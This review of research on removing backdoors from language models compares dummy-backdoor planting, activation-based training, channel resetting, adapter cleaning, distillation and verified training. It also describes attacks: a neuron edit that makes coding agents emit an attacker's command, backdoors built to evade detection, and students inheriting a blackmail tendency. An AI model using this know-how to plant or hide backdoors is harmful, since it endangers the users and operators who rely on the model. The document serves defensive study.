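Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested whether a model that learns to ignore one trigger also starts to ignore others. They used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, and the eight backdoors fell into four classes:

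- switching to French or German
- continuing the text in a very positive or very negative tone
- writing only in capitals or only in lower case
- writing the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"

The researchers planted the backdoors through 50 steps of continued pretraining on web text. Each step used 1,024 passages, and each trigger appeared in about ten of them. To unlearn one backdoor, they trained the model for another 20 steps on new text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the passages but keeping the original continuation. This gave the model about 200 examples that trained it to ignore the trigger. A control model got 20 steps of the same training without any triggers.

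The control's attack success rates did not change, so ordinary forgetting cannot explain what happened in the other runs. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the French backdoor had worked almost every time, but it stopped working when the model unlearned the German backdoor or either of the two that changed letter case. Unlearning the "Bob" sentence left the French backdoor almost intact. Most of these effects also held with the roles of the two backdoors reversed.

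The Gaperon models come closest to a client's situation because their developers inserted the French and German backdoors during the original pretraining. Bouger and colleagues added the other six later, just as a client would add its own backdoor after the attacker's. In the larger Gaperon model, unlearning either language backdoor removed the other, and unlearning the later lower-case backdoor weakened both.

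Backdoors that produce a fixed sentence resisted removal in every model family. In the larger Llama, the fixed sentences still appeared almost every time after the model had unlearned a backdoor from any other class. Bouger and colleagues suggest that these backdoors rely on a broader or more robust mechanism. They may also be stronger, since a model can learn to give one fixed sentence a probability very close to 1. Either explanation is a problem for the client, because an attacker who wants an agent to run one particular command needs a backdoor whose output is much more like a fixed sentence than a change of language.

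Unlearning itself left the larger Llama and Qwen models within about a point of the control on three multiple-choice tests. But a client who adopts this approach must also plant a backdoor, and the 50 planting steps lowered the larger Qwen model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 74.7 to 70.0, while the larger Llama lost only 0.9 points. Bouger and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's loss to the continued pretraining and not to the backdoors.

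### Measuring the overlap between two removals

To explain why some removals spread and others do not, Bouger and colleagues compared how they change the model's activations, the numbers that its components compute while processing text. They take text containing the trigger of backdoor b and record how far each component's activation moves when the model unlearns b. They then do the same, on the same text, for a model that has unlearned a different backdoor b′. The distance between the two removals is

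sum over all components of |movement after unlearning b′ − movement after unlearning b|

Suppose a model has three components, and unlearning the French backdoor changes their activations by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If unlearning the German backdoor changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the distance between the two sets of changes is 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2. If unlearning the "Bob" backdoor changes them by 0, 0.4 and 0.1, its distance from the French changes is 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1. Unlearning the German backdoor is therefore much more similar to unlearning the French one.

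In the larger Llama, removal disabled the French backdoor when the distance ended below 300, but not otherwise. Attack success stayed high until the distance fell below a critical point, then dropped sharply. The rank correlation between distance and remaining attack success was between 0.88 and 0.95 across the Llama and Qwen models, where 1 means that a greater distance always went with a higher success rate. It was about 0.7 in the Gaperon models.

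These correlations are probably inflated, because many of the data points are successive steps of the same training run. They also depend on how the researchers measured movement. When they used ordinary distance instead of their usual measure, the angle between the old and new activations, the correlation for the larger Qwen model fell from 0.90 to 0.73. The measure also ignores direction, so two removals that push a component equally far in opposite directions count as identical.

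A client cannot use this measure to check whether a removal has worked, because calculating it requires text containing the trigger, which the client doesn't know, and a model that has already unlearned the backdoor.

### Planting a backdoor in order to remove it

Bouger and colleagues propose that defenders plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope that any hidden backdoor disappears too. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this on models that already contained an attacker's backdoor, which made them comply with harmful requests. The defender first fine-tuned the model to comply whenever a request contained a nonsense word the defender had chosen, then fine-tuned it on 200 requests containing the same word, paired with refusals.

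The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three kinds of attacker's trigger. Attack success is the share of 99 triggered harmful requests that the model did not refuse. Another language model rated the helpfulness of ordinary answers from 0 to 10, and the last column gives the range of these ratings across the three backdoors. BEEAR and CROW are alternative methods that work on the model's internal activations.

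| Defence | Nonsense word | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% | 5.0–5.3 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% | 5.3–5.4 |
| CROW | 75.8% | 90.9% | 76.8% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Planting and removing | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% | 5.2–5.4 |

Attack success also fell to 3% or less in a Qwen and a Mistral model, although the Mistral model's helpfulness score dropped from about 4.6 to between 4.0 and 4.2.

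The nonsense-word result may overstate how well the method works. Before the client planted its backdoor, the client's word already made that Llama model comply with 33% of harmful requests, compared with 5% when the request contained no added word. The attacker's backdoor evidently responded to strange words in general. That sensitivity cannot explain the other two results, because the client's word had little effect on those models before planting.

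Iwahana and colleagues attribute the success to mechanisms that the backdoors share. They measured the average change that each trigger caused in the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the changes for two triggers of the same kind had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0, where 1 means the same direction. For two triggers of different kinds, it was often 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity may be due to the triggers leading to similar answers.

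*Backdoor Collapse* describes Locphylax, a method that plants known triggers in a model so that the unknown backdoor's internal representation clusters with theirs. The method then fine-tunes the model to give harmless answers. The average attack success rate afterwards was 4.41%.

In Iwahana and colleagues' experiment, the client knew what the backdoor was for but not what triggered it. Planting and then removing a backdoor that made the model insult the user did not reliably remove another that made it comply with harmful requests. The researchers suggest planting several backdoors for different purposes, which would take more resources and might damage the model.

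This seems to conflict with Bouger and colleagues' results, where unlearning a backdoor that changed case also removed one that changed language. But all their triggers had the same form, and they acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore any sequence of three odd words. In one check, they replaced the trigger of the positive-tone backdoor with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but unlearning the owl backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. Since these two backdoors had not strongly influenced each other before the replacement, the check does not settle how much the form of the trigger matters.

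### An attacker who expects the planting

Neither group tested an attacker who knew about the defence. Iwahana and colleagues argue that preparing for it is difficult, because the client chooses the dummy trigger after receiving the model. But the defence works only if the choice of dummy trigger makes little difference, and in that case an attacker can plant and remove a dummy backdoor with their own trigger and expect much the same effect as the client's. They can repeat this until they find a backdoor that survives, just as other attackers have practised against ordinary fine-tuning.

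Both groups say such an attacker would aim for a backdoor that changes the model's activations in an unusual way. There is some evidence that attackers can control those changes. The post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes backdoored models trained to match clean models' activations on triggered prompts. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* benchmarks detection methods and includes a backdoor designed to evade them. None of the methods reliably exposed the hidden behaviour. These experiments concern detection, so they do not show that such a backdoor would also survive planting and removal.

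### Training against a harmful internal shift

BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the two-level idea of I-BAU to language models, but searches for a harmful change to the activations instead of the input. An inner search finds a single shift that makes the model behave badly when added to its activations for many different prompts. An outer step trains the model to behave well despite the shift. The client needs full access to the weights. The client also needs examples of good and bad behaviour, and so must again have some idea of what the backdoor does.

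To see how this can fail, suppose a layer computes two numbers, and the model complies with a harmful request if either exceeds 1. The search may find that adding 0.8 to the first number is enough, and training then stops that change from working, but a trigger that raises the second number still works. Something like this may explain why BEEAR left the Shakespearean backdoor with a success rate of 58.6%. BEEAR did much better against the nonsense word, but it reduced the model's helpfulness from 5.3 to 1.6. These figures come from the designers of a competing method, and more careful tuning might have avoided some of the loss in helpfulness.

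CROW (2025) trains the model to keep its activations consistent from layer to layer. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, found that much of its reported success came from the learning rate. The original experiments fine-tuned small add-on weights at a learning rate of 0.001, at least five times the usual value. At normal learning rates, CROW left attack success fairly high, and plain fine-tuning on the same data at 0.001 also reduced attack success significantly. A method's apparent effect in published comparisons can therefore be one that any sufficiently aggressive training would have had.

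An earlier method, in *Simulate and Eliminate*, simulates the unknown trigger, then trains the model to overwrite the behaviour it causes. The method does not need a clean model for comparison.

### Suppressing components that planted backdoors share

Li and Kim also plant backdoors, but use them to decide which parts of the model to reset. They first undid the attacker's changes to a backdoored Llama model with 7 billion parameters, one part at a time. Undoing the changes to the MLPs, which process each token separately, removed the backdoor, but undoing those to the attention modules, which carry information between tokens, did not. The backdoor was spread so widely that removing it required undoing the MLP changes in at least twelve consecutive blocks of the network. Deleting a few suspicious units is therefore unlikely to be enough.

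Their method has three stages:

1. The client makes six pairs of copies of the suspect model. In each pair, one copy learns a new backdoor and the other trains only on the clean data, so the difference between them isolates the effect of the backdoor.
2. The client scores every channel (a group of weights belonging to one unit) and resets those with the highest scores.
3. The client fine-tunes the model on about 200 clean examples to repair the damage.

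A channel's score is

average size of its change + 0.01 × average agreement between the changes

Agreement is the cosine similarity between a channel's changes in two copies, with negative values counted as zero. If the channel changes by (0.03, 0.04) in one copy and (0.04, 0.03) in the other, both changes have size 0.05 and their agreement is 0.96, so the score is about 0.060. If the second change is (−0.04, 0.03) instead, the agreement is zero and the score is 0.050.

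In Li and Kim's tests, ranking channels by size accounted for most of the drop in backdoor success, although they present agreement across different backdoors as the sign of a shared mechanism. Size alone reduced one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 10.3%, and the full score reduced it to 10.7%. Agreement alone left it at 77.0%. Including agreement did preserve slightly more of the model's ability.

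The next table shows attack success averaged over five kinds of trigger. One backdoor made the model insult the user, and the other made it refuse harmless requests. The last column gives results when the client could change only a small set of add-on weights.

| Model and backdoor | On delivery | Fine-tuning alone | Li and Kim, full model | Li and Kim, add-on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, insults | 28.2% | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
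| Llama 13B, insults | 52.4% | 52.2% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| Mistral 7B, insults | 57.8% | 45.5% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Llama 7B, refusals | 82.0% | 82.7% | 6.7% | 10.8% |
| Llama 13B, refusals | 87.7% | 87.8% | 26.5% | 12.9% |

For the last row, the paper reports a delivery average of 84.75%, but the five rates it lists average 87.7%. The low starting figure for insults in the smaller Llama is also misleading, because two of the five triggers worked less than 5% of the time before any defence.

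The treatment reduced the models' abilities about as much as fine-tuning alone did. In the smaller Llama with an insult backdoor, accuracy on school mathematics problems was 17.6% after the full-model treatment and 17.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 23.0% in the original clean model.

The method needs less prior knowledge than BEEAR, but more than the paper's title implies. In the illustrated example, the attacker's backdoor produces the reply "You are stupid!", and the client's planted backdoors produce other insults. Channels identified this way also worked against insult backdoors with different triggers, in one case cutting attack success from 60% to 5%. When Li and Kim used them against a backdoor that caused refusals, attack success fell only from about 99% to 84%. Like Iwahana and colleagues, they conclude that the client has to train on the right kind of behaviour.

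The client must also decide how much to reset. In the Mistral model, with access to add-on weights only, resetting MLP channels and two attention heads left attack success at 53.3%, while resetting eight heads instead of two left it at 8.1%. A client who doesn't have the trigger could tune this setting only on another backdoor that they made themselves. Li and Kim report no test against an attacker who anticipated the method.

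*Plato's Form* includes such a test. Its method, ProtoPurify, compares a suspect model with patterns extracted in advance from many pairs of clean and backdoored models, and suppresses only the components that match. The paper reports that ProtoPurify balances removing backdoors against preserving the model's abilities better than six other methods, including on adaptive backdoors. Preparing the pairs of models takes considerable work, so the paper suggests that a specialist service could do it for clients.

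### Cleaning add-on weights

Many developers adapt a language model without changing its original weights. They train an adapter, a pair of narrow matrices whose product is added to a large weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536. A client who trusts the original model can remove any backdoor in the adapter by discarding the adapter, but then loses the skill it was meant to add. Purification tries to remove the backdoor while keeping that skill.

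The Russian news report *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* (Antipov, 2026) describes a method that finds the directions in the adapter through which a backdoor acts and removes them mathematically, without retraining. The attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to below 10%, and the model kept most of its original and added abilities.

Removing a direction means subtracting the part of each column that lies along it, and the calculation is the same whether the direction is harmful or useful. If a column is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The column's length falls by 20%, from 5 to 4, and its squared length falls by 36%.

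*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested this kind of cleaning on an adapter with no backdoor, which had taught a model to reply concisely. Removing one direction reduced the adapter's overall size by 23%, and the average reply grew from 56 to 119 characters, closer to the original model's wordy style. But on a poisoned adapter, the same kind of removal raised the share of answers in the required format from 50.0% to 91.7%. The paper recommends screening adapters for suspicious behaviour first, rather than cleaning every one as a precaution. However, screening is least useful against backdoors that ordinary tests cannot reveal.

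*LoRA-Patch* (2026) uses the trusted original model as a guide, comparing the internal direction associated with refusing requests before and after an adapter is added. The direction moved moderately with one clean adapter and much further with five backdoored ones. The client can check for this movement without knowing the trigger, though one clean adapter is little evidence of how much movement is normal. A backdoor that inserts flaws into code might not affect refusal.

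### Steering without training

The internal directions used by some of these methods could also be used for activation steering, which takes less computation. It leaves the weights unchanged and pushes the activations away from the backdoor while the model is running. This requires access to the activations but no gradient descent, so having a zero gradient would not protect a persistent backdoor.

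Harabor, Ye and colleagues, in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), tested steering on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They derived the steering direction from six questions that Anthropic had used to detect sleeper agents. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions, so a direction that helps to detect a backdoor evidently does not necessarily control it. No single steering setting switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but a client who had the trigger could use it for training instead.

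Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers. Bouger and colleagues measured ability only with such tests, which is a reason for caution about their results too.

### Distillation and merging

Distillation, which trains a new student model on the suspect model's answers, does not pass a signature backdoor on to the student. The same is not guaranteed for ordinary backdoors in language models, because planting one may slightly change the model's answers to clean prompts.

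The student is most at risk if it starts from the same weights as the suspect model did. Let θ₀ be those starting weights and θ₀ + d the suspect model's weights, where d is small. On a training input x, the two models' outputs differ by approximately J·d, where J lists how strongly the output depends on each weight. With half the squared difference as the loss, one step at learning rate η changes the student's weights by

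η × (J·d) × J

The inner product of this change with d is η(J·d)², which is never negative. The student therefore moves towards the suspect model's weights unless J·d is zero, even if x has nothing to do with the backdoor.

Suppose d = (0.1, 0.2), with the second weight responsible for the backdoor, and J = (1, 0.5) on a clean input. The outputs differ by 0.2, and a step with η = 0.5 changes the student's weights by (0.1, 0.05). The student has acquired a quarter of the backdoor weight without training on the trigger. If the second weight is inactive on clean inputs, as with a signature verifier, then J = (1, 0) and the change is (0.05, 0), so the student acquires none of the backdoor weight.

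In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated the effect, which they called "subliminal learning". A student model trained on number sequences from a model with a particular preference acquired that preference, but generally only if both had started from the same base model. A client who distils a suspect version of Llama into a fresh copy of the same Llama model therefore runs this risk, and could reduce it by choosing an unrelated model as the student.

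Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), describe further cases in which students inherited unwanted traits, including political censorship and a tendency to blackmail. Removing examples that obviously display the trait from the distillation data does not always prevent this. Because these traits do not need a trigger, the results do not show how often a backdoor would pass to a student.

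*DUP* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) first detects poisoned inputs, then uses distillation in the opposite way, training a student to give different answers from the suspect model on those inputs. The client therefore needs some poisoned inputs, which someone who has only downloaded a finished model usually doesn't have.

*Lethe* (2025) mixes weights instead of answers. It trains a clean model on a data set less than a tenth the size of the original training set and merges it with the suspect model. In the toy loan model, an equal mixture with a clean model that has the same w but no backdoor weight reduces the backdoor weight from 5 to 2.5, which still outweighs the rejected applicant's score of −0.96. The backdoor fails only when the clean model's share exceeds about 81%, at which point the client mostly receives the model they trained themselves.

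## Trusting a model that someone else trained

A client who cleans a model without knowing the trigger cannot measure whether the backdoor is gone. How much this matters depends partly on how common backdoored weights are and what other protection the client can get.

### How many products use outside weights

Many developers now build products on model weights from outside suppliers. In a global survey that the research firm SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026, 79% of developers adding AI functions to their applications used open models, whose weights anyone can download. Of the developers using open models, 51% ran them in production, or about 40% of all developers adding AI functions.

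Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many models. According to its *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026), open-weight models accounted for 29% of the gateway's tokens in June but just under 4% of the spending. Their share reached a record 62% on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). These figures cover only one gateway. Only about one in eight of its enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June, so a few heavy users may account for much of the open-weight traffic.

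Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lazare, veni foras* that users frequently download a compressed, fine-tuned or merged copy of a model from a public hub rather than the developer's original release. Whoever made the copy could have added a backdoor.

### Confirmed attacks

Attackers already use model hubs such as Hugging Face, but the documented attacks mostly involve malicious code in the files that accompany a model. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that copied an OpenAI release and included a script that installed data-stealing software on Windows computers. It had over 200,000 downloads. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* reports a supposed language model, found in March 2026, that contained no real weights. Loading its 10-kilobyte file gave the attacker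 remote access to the computer. It had 108 downloads, and none of the site's scanners had flagged it. The security company Rapid7 also found remote-access malware in model files.

Fine-tuning does not prevent these attacks, because the malicious code runs as soon as someone loads the model or starts the script. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats such tampering as a problem for ordinary malware scanning. Poisoned weights are harder to find because they contain no malicious code.

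The best-documented examples of tampered weights in circulation come from researchers. Zeng and colleagues recount that in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open model to state one falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The model still performed normally on standard tests. Gaperon's developers planted language-switching backdoors in their own models.

The lack of known criminal cases is good evidence against some possibilities and weak evidence against others. Suppose that k backdoored models are in circulation, and that each has a probability d of being discovered and publicly confirmed. If the discoveries are independent, then

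probability of no confirmed case = (1 − d)^k

If there were five clumsy backdoors and investigators had an even chance of finding each, the probability of finding none would be only 3%, so the absence of known cases would be informative. With 50 well-hidden backdoors and a 1% chance of finding each, that probability would be 61%. Inspection cannot find a white-box undetectable backdoor at all, so investigators would have to catch it in use. Even if they saw an agent run a malicious command, they might blame instructions hidden in a web page it had read.

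The lack of cases may also mean that attackers have had no need for backdoored weights. Malicious code in a model file works immediately and takes much less skill. Attackers could turn to backdoored weights if hubs get better at catching such code, or if backdoors become easier to make.

### Editing fewer than ten neurons

Two Microsoft reports from November 2026 are about attacks on agents through their weights. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned data sets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code. Zeng and colleagues demonstrate a backdoor that requires changing fewer than ten neurons, the individual units of the network.

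One attack rewrote the weights of neurons that contributed almost nothing to the model's normal answers. The neurons stayed nearly inactive until a trigger appeared, then made the model output a short command. A short command is enough to take over an agent's computer because it can download a longer program. The attacker must be able to change the stored weights, which an employee or someone with a stolen account might manage. Claude Code, an AI coding agent, discovered the underlying weakness in February 2026.

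After researchers edited seven neurons in a model with 8 billion parameters, it produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the untriggered ones. In a 27-billion-parameter model with six edited neurons, the success rate ranged from 51.0% to 83.7%, depending on how many examples the researchers used. The larger model completed 37 of 88 terminal tasks after editing, compared with 41 before, a difference that could be due to chance. The attack figures come from the models' predictions on recorded sessions, so they may not match how agents behave when acting freely.

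In their main experiments, Zeng and colleagues do not test whether the edits survive further training. Neurons that are nearly inactive on clean data receive only small gradients, so further training should change them slowly. But when Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned an image classifier with a hand-edited backdoor, the backdoor disappeared within one epoch. The edited neurons are also natural candidates for pruning, since the model hardly uses them otherwise. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this, but say it does not establish whether a given pruning rule would remove the backdoor.

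Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by the most capable AI agents. Zeng and colleagues tested this by giving two agents one checkpoint at a time, with up to two hours for each. The agents had no clean version for comparison and no hint about the trigger.

| Auditor | Checkpoints examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
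|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found 72.8% of the edited checkpoints and Opus found 56.1%. If either flags a model, that is strong evidence of tampering, but neither can provide much assurance that a model is clean. Astra never judged a model clean, and Opus judged 41% of the edited models clean. If 1% of all models had such edits, a clean verdict from Opus would lower a client's estimate of the chance that a model was edited only from 1% to about 0.4%.

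The researchers also built an automatic detector based on patterns in the weights. It caught 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 unedited ones. At those rates, if one model in a thousand had been edited, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real. The detector was trained on the same kind of edits it was tested on, so an attacker who made different changes might escape it. The unedited checkpoints were public models, and counting every alarm on them as false assumes that nobody had tampered with them.

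### What a small success rate means

Cleaning often leaves a backdoor that works occasionally. In the 30-billion-parameter agent of Zhan and colleagues, 7% of triggered cases still succeeded after fine-tuning. That sounds low, but an attacker may be able to try repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

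| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 52% | over 99% | almost 100% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The assumption of independence matters because a rate of 7% could mean that every triggered input has a 7% chance of working, or that 7% of inputs always work and the rest never do. In the second case, repeating a failed input is useless, so the attacker has to vary the request or the surroundings. An attacker who puts the trigger in a public code repository gets this variety without extra effort, because many different agents may read it, and the attacker might need only one of them to respond.

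Laboratory tests are usually too small to rule out such rates. If a backdoor fails in all 100 independent tests, its true success rate could still be about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, 100 real attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To keep the risk over 1,000 attempts below 1%, the rate per attempt would have to be about 0.001%. Confirming this would take roughly 300,000 tests without a success, and the tester would need the trigger.

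### Other ways to protect the client

The alternatives to cleaning address different attackers, and a client can combine several of them.

| Measure | What it provides | Main cost | Attacker it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Weights that no outside trainer has set | A full training run | Someone who poisons the training data |
| Verifying the training | Evidence that the provider followed an agreed procedure | Extra computation, from modest to enormous | Someone who corrupted the data or starting model beforehand |
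| Controlling the random numbers | No backdoor hidden in the random draw | Very little | Someone who tampers with anything else |
| Comparing with a trusted version | A record of what has changed | Access to that version | Someone who backdoored the trusted version |
| Limiting permissions | A limit on the damage | A less useful model and more staff time | Someone who wants an output that the model may give |

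### Training a new model

A bank could train a small loan classifier on its own computers, but training a large language model from scratch is often impractical, as Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *OVIG*.

A client who can afford to train a new model on web text doesn't have to trust someone else to train it, but has to trust a very large number of anonymous authors, some of whom may have poisoned the data as Hu and colleagues did. A cheaper compromise is to get an official release directly from its developer and fine-tune it in-house. This protects against anyone who might tamper with later copies, but not against the developer.

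### Verifying the training

A client who outsources the training can ask the provider to prove that it followed the agreed steps. The provider can do this with a zero-knowledge proof, a short piece of data that the client can check quickly and that a cheating provider has practically no chance of producing. The proof also keeps the provider's data and weights private.

Producing these proofs takes at least 10,000 times as much computation as running the program itself, according to *Verde* (2025). *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reviews a system that reduces this to about 1,000 times for fine-tuning that changes only a small adapter. For models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, that system took 122 to 249 seconds to prove one step. At that rate, a run of 3,000 steps would take roughly ten minutes to train and four to nine days to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for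 LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step, or 14 to 26 hours for the same number of steps, and a laptop could check the final proof in under 0.2 seconds. The two systems ran on different hardware, so their times are not directly comparable.

Proving the pretraining of a large language model is not yet feasible. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) attributes this to the length of training, its randomness and the need to track the model's state from step to step. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), proving one training step took about 15 minutes even for VGG-11, an 11-layer image network.

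Liang and colleagues therefore prove a finished model's score on a test, which is easier. The trainer first publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights to prevent later changes, and the auditor then chooses the test. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the parts of the computation they covered took 131 seconds. Choosing the test after the fingerprint is published stops the trainer from tailoring the model to it, but a backdoored model can get the same score as a clean one if the test contains no trigger.

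Repeating part of the training takes much less computation than proving all of it. In OVIG, a system by Su and colleagues, the client publishes the starting model, data, settings and random numbers in advance. After the provider has finished and can no longer alter its records, a committee repeats randomly chosen stretches of the training and compares the gradients, allowing for small differences between types of hardware. On a Qwen3 model, this added 14.3% to the computation, and none of the attacks the researchers tried succeeded.

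The method assumes that most of the committee is honest. It is not designed to detect deviations too small to show up in the gradients, and it excludes attacks on the optimiser's stored state. Random checks can also miss tampering that affects only a small part of the run. If a provider tampers with one stretch out of 100 and the committee checks ten, the committee will miss the tampering 90% of the time. OVIG relies on a deposit that a provider loses if caught. In this example, only a deposit of more than $9 million would deter a provider who expected to gain $1 million from the backdoor. Few clients could estimate what a backdoor is worth to an attacker.

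A client could also pay several providers to do the same training and have a referee settle any disagreement, an approach that *Verde* applies to machine learning. One honest provider is enough, but the client pays for the training at least twice. Trusted hardware, which certifies what program it has run, is faster, but the client must trust the chip's manufacturer, and Su and colleagues note that attackers may still get around the hardware's isolation.

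All these checks cover only the agreed training run. If a client asks a provider to fine-tune a model that already has a backdoor, an honest provider can prove that it did the fine-tuning as agreed, but that proof doesn't show that the backdoor is gone.

### Controlling the random numbers

Goldwasser and colleagues hid backdoors in a model's random starting values, where checking the program and the data would not reveal them. To prevent this, they suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them correctly, or that several servers generate them together.

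Joint generation works even if the participants distrust one another. Suppose the bank and Snoogle need a random digit. Each secretly picks a digit and publishes a commitment, which hides the digit but prevents any later change. They then reveal their digits, add them and keep the last digit of the sum. If the bank picked 4 and Snoogle picked 9, the result is 3. As long as one of them picked at random, every result is equally likely. Snoogle could still refuse to reveal its digit after seeing the bank's, so the bank must treat a refusal as cheating rather than start again.

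More simply, the client can choose a short random seed, from which a standard program generates all the numbers needed. The client can then generate the starting weights from the same seed and compare them with the trainer's, which takes very little computation. But the client also needs evidence that training began from those weights. OVIG can provide it, because its published task fixes both the starting model and the random numbers. None of this helps a client who downloads a finished model, because the random numbers have already been drawn.

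### Comparing with a trusted version

If a model is supposed to be identical to an official release, the client can compare the cryptographic fingerprints of the two. A match shows that nobody has changed the weights since the release. If the supplier has legitimately fine-tuned the model, the client has to judge whether the changes look normal. Fine-tuning usually changes weights across the model, while the edits made by Zeng and colleagues changed a few neurons a great deal. Microsoft recommends comparing the model with the official release before deployment and after every update, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*.

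This makes the comparison well suited to finding that backdoor. It is less promising against one planted by ordinary fine-tuning, whose changes may be as broad as legitimate ones. Li and Kim, for example, found a backdoor spread across many blocks of the network.

The client also needs to know that the earlier version is genuine. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of a model's origin and later changes. A signature shows who released a file and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe. Zeng and colleagues also warn that popularity is not evidence of safety. The fake OpenAI release, for example, was downloaded 200,000 times.

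### Limiting what the model may do

Restricting permissions works whether or not anyone can find or remove the backdoor. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft advises giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in an isolated environment and restricting outgoing network traffic. A person should approve high-impact actions, such as running commands or changing permissions. *Kerkoporta* also recommends isolation and minimal access, because the checkpoint itself may be compromised.

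These measures would block much of what the neuron-editing attack could do. An agent without internet access cannot download the attacker's program, and one without access to passwords cannot send them anywhere. But the agent can then do less by itself, and someone has to review its requests.

The bank's loan classifier is harder to protect in this way, because approving loans is both its job and what the attacker wants. The bank could require a person to review every large loan, which would limit the size of each loss but not the number of small losses. Similarly, isolating a coding agent does not stop it from writing subtly flawed code that the client later installs elsewhere.

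### Buying computing power or expertise

Verified training suits a client who knows exactly what to compute and lacks only the computing power. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the problem is much harder when the client also needs the trainer's expertise. If the bank does not know which architecture, data or learning algorithm to use, it cannot specify a procedure for Snoogle to follow. Snoogle could then choose a procedure that plants the backdoor and prove that it followed that procedure exactly.

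A client could instead verify the result of training. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) proposes certificates of a model's statistical validity, which a provider creates once, after training, and any user can check later. These would help a client who doubts that a model suits its data, but a statistical guarantee about typical inputs gives little assurance about a trigger that almost never occurs by chance. Mitigation without detection would suit this client better, but the existing proofs require labels with a simple mathematical structure.

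The client could also have Snoogle write the training procedure and a different provider run it with random numbers from the bank. An independent expert could review the procedure first, and a few pages of instructions are much easier to review than billions of weights. The arrangement would fail if the reviewer missed a malicious architecture or data source, or if Snoogle and the second provider worked together. It is also unavailable for most downloaded models, whose developers have already made these choices.

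### Whether cleaning is still worthwhile

Cleaning takes fewer resources than most of these alternatives, and many clients fine-tune their models anyway. It can work well against attackers who do not prepare for it. In the Llama replications, ordinary fine-tuning removed all three backdoors that other people had built. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agent backdoors that nobody had optimised to last, and found outcomes ranging from complete erasure to full persistence. Since a client does not know what kind of attacker it faces, even unreliable cleaning may be worth a few hours of computing.

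Partial cleaning can also expose an attacker. An attacker needs only one attempt if the backdoor always works, but about 14 on average if it works 7% of the time. If monitoring catches 5% of failed attempts, the client has about a 40% chance of noticing the attacker before the first success. This benefit disappears if failed attempts look like ordinary inputs, as a refused loan application would.

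Cleaning can make a client more confident without making the model safe, especially if the supplier designed the backdoor to survive further training, as Zhan and colleagues did. Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can hide a backdoor from detection methods without removing it, so a client should inspect a model before cleaning it and keep the original copy.

False confidence does the most harm when it changes how the client uses the model. Suppose an attacker can make ten attempts, and cleaning reduces the chance that at least one succeeds from 100% to 52%. If the client then gives the model wider access, so that a successful attack would do twice as much damage, the expected damage is slightly higher than before cleaning. A client who cleans a model should therefore limit its permissions as strictly as if the cleaning had failed.
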